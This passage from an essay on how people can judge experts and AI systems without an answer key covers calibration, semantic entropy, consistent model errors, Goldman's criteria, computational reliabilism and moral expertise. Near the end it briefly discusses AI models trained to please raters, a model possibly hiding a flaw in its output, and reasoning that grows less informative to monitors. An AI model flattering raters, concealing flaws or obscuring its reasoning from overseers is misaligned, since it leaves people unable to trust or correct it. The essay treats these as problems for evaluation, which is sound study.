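He argues that a system which doesn't know the labels can prepare an item that passes one challenge but not both, and that its chance of surviving r rounds is (1/4)^r. For the three rounds he used, that is 1 in 64. This appears to be too low, because a cheating system prepared for one challenge passes whenever the verifier picks that one, which is half the time. Its chance of surviving three rounds is then at least 1 in 8. More rounds would still make cheating unlikely to succeed, so this alone would not ruin the method.

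A more serious problem is that both challenges test only whether the system can find an item that gets the same results on the criteria, not whether the label is right. A system could do this perfectly and still combine the criteria by the wrong rule. In the experiment with strings, a decision tree (a program that sorts items by a series of questions) passed on 100% of the items, but only 62.2% of its labels were right. The language model o3-mini passed on only 81.3%, but 99.8% of its labels were right.

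When de Wynter gave the systems items that needed a different rubric, the pass rates fell sharply, to 4.8% for the decision tree and 28% for o3-mini. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 judged a chatbot's answers in West Frisian, a language with few labelled examples. GPT-4.1 passed on about 87% of the items with the right rubric and about 1% with the wrong one. A model with no known ability in West Frisian passed on only about 35% with the right rubric. The method can evidently detect a system that is applying the wrong criteria or cannot apply the right ones.

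The algorithm still needs an answer key, because the verifier has to know how the criteria apply to each item. That is easy when the task is to count ones. But one criterion in the West Frisian rubric is that the chatbot's response "must be correct", and a verifier who could judge that without help could already mark the responses. GPT-4.1 also acted as verifier, and de Wynter had first used examples labelled by native speakers to choose the prompts that worked best. He acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure", and that any trust it establishes is relative to the rubric. For the questions about 1914, nobody has a rubric that leads from observable facts to the right answer.

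### Stated confidence

A system can also attach a confidence level to each answer. An evaluator could use these levels to estimate reliability if the system were calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are true, and likewise for every other level. Suppose the system gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and 60% to another 100. If it is calibrated, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are true, so the evaluator can estimate its reliability at about 75% without checking any answers.

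But she can find out whether it is calibrated only by marking answers, because a calibrated system and a wildly overconfident one can give the same list of percentages. If 80 answers in the first group and 55 in the second are true, the system was too confident by 10 points and by 5. The average gap weighted by group size, which researchers call the expected calibration error, is 7.5 points. Once she knows the gaps, she can correct for them, though only on questions like the ones she marked.

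A system can also be well calibrated without knowing the answers. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict the tosses better than chance.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking it, by putting the same question to it many times and seeing how much its answers vary. Simply comparing the wording would exaggerate the variation, because "1912" and "It opened in 1912" are the same answer. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a solution in *Nature*. They used a language model to group answers that mean the same thing, then calculated what they called semantic entropy:

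−Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If a model answers ten times that a bridge opened in 1912, the entropy is 0. If it says 1912 five times, 1913 three times and 1915 twice, the entropy is about 1.03. High entropy suggests that the model is making the answer up. Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to detect errors that a model makes every time, for example because its training data were wrong.

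Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the simplest version of this method, in which a model's confidence is the share of its attempts that give its most common answer. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times each, and collected 265,000 answers. Confidence correlated positively with correctness for every model and set of questions, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59).

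The largest model was the most consistent, but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the science questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Part of the agreement came from models favouring particular positions in the list of options. These models date from 2025, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check that included Claude Opus 4.7.

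Asking a model how sure it is may not work any better. Ding compared three measures of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence on 50 of the science questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement between attempts, 0.21 with the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The sample was too small to show which measure was best, and the model stated its confidence in a usable form on only 39 of the 50 questions. Averaging the three measures reduced the calibration error from at least 30 points to 13, but the average was no better than agreement alone at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.30.

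### Errors that repeat themselves

Suppose a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1912, when it opened in 1921. It answers 1912 however the evaluator words the question, and answers no when she asks whether the bridge opened after 1915. Its semantic entropy is 0, and it may report being 95% sure. She could still catch the error if it contradicted another of the model's answers, such as that the bridge's designer was born in 1905. But if the model has also learned a wrong birth date from the same source, the two wrong dates won't contradict each other.

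In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how common such errors are in finance. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional exams and company reports, then changed the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, reordering the options or translating them. Consistency was a good sign of correctness overall, since the models were wrong in about 6% of the cases where their answers were highly consistent and about 34% of the others.

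Nearly 90% of the cases were highly consistent, so they contained 60% of the errors. An evaluator who accepted only consistent answers would have cut the error rate from about 8.7% to 5.8%. Raising the consistency threshold would have helped little, because in 77.7% of the consistently wrong cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend marking a small sample of answers before relying on consistency in a new field.

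Errors that a model repeats on every attempt may make up a larger share of the total as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but at least as many that repeated. Suppose a small model makes 10 errors that vary and 5 that repeat, and a larger one makes 2 that vary and 5 that repeat. Asking each question several times could reveal 10 of the small model's 15 errors, but only 2 of the larger model's 7.

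## Training, method and incentives as proxies, with moral questions as the test

An evaluator who cannot judge the answers of a person or a program can often still learn how they acquired their knowledge, what method they use and who profits from their answers. For example, a model that learned a wrong date from its training data may repeat it every time she asks. If she knew that the data came from a careless source, she could expect such mistakes without knowing the right date.

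### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including any degrees or licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

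Counting experts helps only if they form their views at least partly independently, and a track record requires questions whose answers someone has checked. The other three proxies (training, method and incentives) seem to require less of the novice.

Goldman describes credentials as a kind of agreement, in which members of a profession certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods and accepted the facts they consider fundamental. A degree in astronomy therefore shows that astronomers think someone knows astronomy, just as a diploma in astrology shows that astrologers think someone knows astrology. But astronomers also have successes that anyone can see, such as correctly predicting eclipses. Goldman thinks a novice who has seen some experts succeed can reasonably trust the people they train and recommend, although some experts are better teachers or stricter examiners than others.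 Credentials without such successes may mean little. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many credentials.

An expert's interests can make her lie, or distort her opinion even when she is honest. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits.

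Researchers could find this difference without knowing how good the drugs were, which makes funding an attractive proxy. But the difference alone doesn't show which studies were wrong, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. If half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, at least 90% of the bad drugs in the company-sponsored studies did not receive one. Under that assumption, a conclusion that is not unfavourable raises the odds that the drug is good by a factor of at most 1.1 when a company sponsored the study, compared with as much as about 4 when a nonprofit did.

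A bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it, because the novice has no unbiased expert in the field to compare with the others. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence when they compete for money, and fields that overlook evidence because they have excluded people with certain viewpoints.

### Following an argument and judging a performance

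Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Tom, disagree about whether a bridge is safe. If a novice can confirm Ruth's measurements and follow Ruth's calculation to its conclusion, the novice has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. She believes the conclusion because of the argument, regardless of who gave it. Usually a novice can't do this, because she doesn't know whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion.

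The novice can still go by how well the engineers answer each other's objections. If Ruth does better, the novice may infer that Ruth knows more and is therefore more likely to be right about the bridge. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. It is an inference to the best explanation, because Ruth's greater knowledge would explain her better performance. Hardwig stressed that a layperson lacks the expert's reasons, but Goldman replies that she may have her own reasons for thinking the expert's reasons are good.

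The inference fails if something else explains the performance. Tom may know just as much but debate poorly, or Ruth may have spent a week with a coach. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in courts where each side hires its own witnesses. If a lawyer hired Ruth because she performs well, her performance is weaker evidence that she knows about bridges.

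### Does using the criteria take expertise?

Goldman hoped that a novice could use his list of criteria to tell good experts from bad ones without becoming an expert. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that using the list well takes expertise the novice lacks. He accepts that people use such criteria and that they are appropriate signs of reliability, but he thinks they fail when a novice is really unsure whom to trust, especially when one side has prepared for her questions.

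He considers how the criteria apply to disputes such as the one about climate change. Someone paid by an industry to deny global warming will have polished rebuttals, and may well beat a climate scientist who has never learned to debate. Credentials don't settle the matter either, because the deniers' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. If the novice points out that nearly all climate scientists agree, the deniers call it groupthink. Scientists routinely and rightly rely on each other's work, so to judge that charge she would have to know how much reliance is healthy in that field.

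The deniers also say that climate scientists have interests too, because they need grants. Levy adds that the tobacco industry paid for genuine research into other, rare causes of lung cancer, and that it takes expertise to see why this money was corrupting when government grants were not. Even a mechanic's track record is less clear than it looks, because a driver can tell that her new brake pads work but not that the old ones needed replacing.

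Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions outside his field. A specialist in the evolution of viruses may be a poor judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. A novice who tries to decide which of two specialists is right about lockdowns knows even less, so Levy expects her to be at least as unreliable.

The comparison may be too harsh, since, as Levy notes, choosing between two answers can take less knowledge than working one out. His examples are also a selected group. He says that when a criterion is easy to apply, people have usually already applied it and ended the dispute. In the disputes that remain, the unreliable side has acquired the right features. A feature that both sides have doesn't help anyone choose between them, though it may still help with other choices, such as choosing a dentist.

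Levy gives the criteria the smaller role of extending trust that someone already has. A person who trusts the major universities can extend that trust to a scientist with a degree from one of them. This works if her initial trust is well placed. People who reject climate science typically extend trust in the same way, but their initial trust is less well placed, and Levy doesn't think checking credentials more carefully would change their minds. He allows that the criteria filter out some bad testimony and that an occasional reminder to use them can help. But he would put more effort into institutions that make the visible signs of trustworthiness match reliability. Trade associations and regulators did something similar for buyers when towns grew too large for people to know the sellers.

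Goldman can partly answer Levy's objection, because a chain of trust can begin with something a novice saw for herself, such as an eclipse that occurred when predicted. The objection is much harder to answer where the two sides dispute the record or where no record exists.

### Reliability indicators for algorithms

People who use a complicated program are in a similar position, since nobody can examine every step that produced its output. One response is to make the program transparent by showing which variables and functions led to the result. Durán prefers to judge it from outside, and calls his approach computational reliabilism. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of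 reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types:

- **Technical performance:** low error rates, tests against independent data, and methods with a history of success.
- **Scientific practice:** accepted theories and concepts built into the program, and people who know the subject among its makers.
- **Social construction of reliability:** debate, testing and replication by the wider scientific community.

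Durán's main example is a BenevolentAI system that searches biomedical papers and data. In 2020 researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system used a search method that had worked well elsewhere, and it included known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Other doctors warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers largely accepted the warning.

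None of the types is enough by itself. Durán describes a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but the figures reflected the care that asthma patients had received. A doctor who assumed that the program was comparing patients with the same care would draw a dangerous conclusion. An indicator can also lose its value in a new place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgment of local doctors. (That is an agreement rate, so it doesn't show who was right.)

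The indicators give an evaluator reason to think that the algorithm is reliable, and its reliability gives her reason to believe the output. Somebody still has to establish that algorithms with these features tend to be right. Durán reports that further laboratory tests confirmed the researchers' view of baricitinib. Before then, the indicators were useful as a proxy because they could justify paying for those tests. But if nobody could ever test the drug, the evaluator would have to keep relying on the indicators alone.

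### Rare disasters, users and stakes

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that an algorithm's reliability cannot depend only on how often it is right, because a single error may be bad enough to justify withdrawing trust. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. On the new rocket, that software failed when converting a velocity into a number format too small to hold it.

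Durán replies that a disaster of this kind points to a fault in the indicators. People may have used the wrong ones, missed one they needed, or relied on one outside the conditions in which it works. For example, the program NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, and nobody who judged the program reliable had considered this possibility. He also suggests rerunning an algorithm after a serious error. If independent runs produce the same error, it was probably not bad luck, and people should look for a systematic fault.

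This is good advice once someone has found an error. Before the launch, however, the engineers had a good record from Ariane 4 and did not know that anything was missing. Durán also assumes that the relevant experts will recognise a serious error when they see one. If an algorithm gives answers that nobody can check, they may never notice a serious error and so have no reason to revise the indicators.

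Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism leaves out the user. The theory is supposed to justify people's beliefs, and people form those beliefs by interpreting what the algorithm shows them. The paper's example is a German project to build a rescue robot for places with dangerous radiation. When the robot's screen displays "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take it as certain that there is a door, while a developer knows that the display doesn't make it certain.

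Suppose the robot labels 100 objects and gets 90 right. An operator who believes every label ends up with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. A trained operator who recognises eight of the wrong labels and ignores them ends up with 90 true beliefs and two false ones. About 98% of her beliefs are true, even though the robot is the same.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the more harm an error would do, the more often an algorithm must be right to count as reliable. They draw on pragmatic encroachment, the philosophical view that the stakes can affect whether someone knows something. For example, a woman passes her bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If little depends on it, she seems to know that it will be open tomorrow, but if a mistake would ruin her, she seems not to know until she has checked. Philosophers disagree about this, but an evaluator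 can avoid the dispute by reporting the 98% and letting others decide whether it is high enough for their purposes. Schmidt and Blatt's advice to examine a system more thoroughly when errors would do more harm is sensible whether or not stakes affect knowledge.

Most users can't carry out such an examination, so Schmidt and Blatt want them to rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test a system together with the people who will use it. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of the main design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. This requires some of the transparency that Durán hoped to do without. It also raises Levy's problem again, because users must now know which certifiers to trust. Schmidt and Blatt answer that free speech in liberal democracies lets critics expose a bad certifier. This answer is more convincing for radiation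 maps, which can be checked with a second instrument, than for subjects where a certifier's mistakes would never show.

### Judging the output or the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers whether people could safely hand over to AI systems the work of making AI systems safe. He contrasts evaluating the output of that work, for example by reading a proposed safety method and looking for flaws, with evaluating the process that produced it.

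Evidence about an AI model's process includes what its developers trained it on, what they rewarded and how it behaves on similar tasks that people can check. A model that was rewarded for pleasing raters resembles Goldman's hired witness, whose future work depends on satisfying the people who pay her. This evidence can also help interpret an output. An evaluator who finds no flaw in a proof can be more confident in it if she has reason to think the system was not trying to hide one.

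Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be a direct view of the process. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a model's visible reasoning had become less informative to monitors. An evaluator who can't rely on the written reasoning has to judge by the model's training and behaviour instead.

### The missing check in ethics

No later event will show whether it is wrong to eat meat or how much a well-off person ought to give to charity. Someone who wants guidance on such questions has no track record to consult, so ethics is a hard test of proxies based on training, method and incentives.

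The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that even if some people are much better than others at answering moral questions, nobody can tell who they are. Her main reason, as Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, is that ethics has no "independent check", meaning an uncontroversial way to tell who is getting moral questions right. She adds that philosophers have studied these questions thoroughly without agreeing, whereas the relevant experts do agree about evolution, which the public also disputes. She concludes that people's views on hotly disputed moral questions do not amount to knowledge, because people have as much reason to suspect themselves of error as to suspect their opponents.

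Michael Cholbi described a similar difficulty in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). Moral experts don't need anyone else's moral advice, and a person who does need it can't tell whether the advice she gets is correct, so she can't tell whether it comes from an expert. Socrates had said much the same about laypeople and doctors, but a patient can at least see whether she recovers.

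McGrath later conceded that a check is not always necessary. She agreed with another philosopher, Nathan King, that the opponents of slavery had good reason to think their judgment better than that of its defenders, because money from the slave trade had skewed the defenders' views. Sherman notes that nobody has independently confirmed that money makes moral views less accurate. The support comes from other subjects, where people can check the answers and have seen financial interests distort opinions. King's argument therefore applies Goldman's evidence from interests to questions that people can't check.

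An evaluator can therefore compare two moral opinions to some extent without a moral answer key, by asking who profits from each, looking for contradictions and checking the facts behind them. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about race. But the philosopher David Killoren, whose work Sherman discusses, argues that many of them knew the same facts as their opponents, had consistent views and still found slavery acceptable. McGrath also asks whether any current dispute is so one-sided that one party clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes about same-sex marriage and the equality of women may be that one-sided.

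### Our future selves and moral philosophers

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that training and method can show who is better at moral questions, even if nobody can mark the answers. His argument has three steps:

1. A person who prepares to answer a moral question becomes more reliable about it, so her future self is epistemically superior to her on that question.
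2. Moral philosophers have the same kind of advantage on moral questions in general, and some further advantages.
3. So moral philosophers are more reliable about moral questions than the average person.

Lohmar uses "preparation" to mean gathering facts, weighing considerations, comparing similar cases, looking for one's own biases and talking to people whose judgment one respects. Moral philosophers spend far more time on this than most people do. Following Peter Singer, Lohmar adds that philosophers are better at judging arguments, understand moral concepts more clearly and know more about moral theories. They can also read what others have written and get criticism from colleagues.

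Lohmar supports this with a thought experiment about an ordinary woman deciding how much to give to charity. She already knows as much about charities as the philosophers do, so any improvement will not come from better facts. She first gets several good hours a week to think about the question. Then she reads the literature, including Singer's comparison between distant poverty and a child drowning in a nearby pond, and the replies to it. Finally, she presents her view to well-informed critics and revises it until it withstands their objections. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that each stage makes her more reliable.

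The evidence for the first step of Lohmar's argument is weaker than it seems. Lohmar says that people expect to improve when they prepare, and that afterwards they can often see what was wrong with their first reaction. But someone who has spent a year reading a cult's pamphlets may also look back on her former views as naive. In both cases, people are judging their earlier views by their later ones. Lohmar can reply that real improvements are often specific, such as discovering that a statistic was false or that one had been favouring oneself. This reply is convincing for mistakes that people can recognise without knowing the right moral answer.

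Preparation can even make someone less reliable if her moral starting points are bad. Suppose a question has a yes/no answer, and each consideration she thinks of has an independent 60% chance of pointing to the right one. She will be right 60% of the time if she goes by a single consideration, and 73% of the time if she thinks of nine and follows the majority. But if each consideration has only a 40% chance of pointing to the right answer, following the majority of nine lowers her reliability from 40% to 27%.

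Lohmar claims that the average person does better than chance on moral questions. He uses the claim to show that philosophers are reliable enough to count as experts, not merely better than a hopeless crowd, but the first step seems to need it too. He defends it by saying that people are less helpless with moral questions than most of them would be with questions of quantum physics. That is plausible for a question such as whether one may torture people for fun, but nobody can count how often people are right about disputed questions.

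Disagreement also limits how reliable moral philosophers can be as a group. If 60% of them answer yes to some question and 40% answer no, then either 60% or 40% of them are right. So their average reliability cannot exceed 60% on questions that divide them like this, and is exactly 50% on questions that divide them evenly. They could still be more reliable than the public, for example if only 30% of the public has the right answer. But they can be highly reliable only on questions where most of them agree.

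Moral philosophers may also agree because they share a bias. Lohmar replies that this would defeat his conclusion only if the bias were specific to moral philosophers and strong enough to cancel all their advantages, which he thinks unlikely. He expects arguments among philosophers to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That works when the philosophers arguing have different biases, but if nearly all of them have had a similar education, they may all overlook the same consideration.

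A bias that philosophers share with everyone else can make both philosophers and the average person unreliable without changing how they compare. Aristotle had time, logical skill, a moral theory and learned colleagues, and he still defended slavery. He may have been more reliable about ethics than most of his neighbours but still wrong on one of the most important moral questions of his time.

Lohmar suggests comparing philosophers' reliability with that of economists and psychologists. He doesn't claim that philosophers are as reliable in their field as doctors or engineers are in theirs. His argument gives no figure for philosophers' reliability, and without an answer key it is hard to see how anyone could supply one.

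### What happens to people who take the advice

The visible results of moral advice may provide the independent check that McGrath says is missing. Suppose a woman often advises her neighbours. She tells one man to apologise to the brother he cheated, and another to stop running his grown daughter's life. A year later, most people who followed her advice are happier and on better terms with their families, and nothing else important in their lives has changed. An onlooker could infer that the advice was right, and that she is right so often because she has moral knowledge.

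The onlooker does need enough moral judgment to count a reconciliation as an improvement and to see that the father has not lost anything he was entitled to keep. But these judgments are simple, and someone who can make them may still need advice on harder questions. Recognising a good result can be easier than working out how to reach it, as with the completed sudoku.

The larger difficulty is that doing right does not always make a person's life better. An employee may lose her job and her friends after following good advice to report her company's fraud, while a man who follows bad advice and hides an inheritance from his sister may live happily. An onlooker who counts the employee as a success and the man as a failure is relying on her own view of what they ought to have done, so the results are no longer an independent check on the advice. Looking only at the advisee's life can also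 miss effects on others. Someone who gives up meat may feel better or worse, but neither would show whether it is wrong to kill animals for food.

People tend to ask for advice when their lives are going badly, and things may then improve whether or not the advice was good, just as a cold clears up without treatment. To judge the advice, an onlooker needs to know how similar people did without it.

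This check is therefore most useful for matters like family quarrels, where treating others well usually improves life for everyone involved. A good record on quarrels gives some reason to trust the adviser about the next one. It is much weaker evidence about abortion or what we owe future generations, where observers would disagree about what counts as a good result.

### Scoring a model's moral advice

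In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The study scores perceived expertise. Even its correctness rating measures what the participants believed, because nobody had an answer key for the dilemmas. If the participants shared a moral mistake, advice that repeated it could have scored higher than advice that corrected it. Developers also commonly train such models on people's approval, so the model may have had more practice than the philosopher at writing what raters like.
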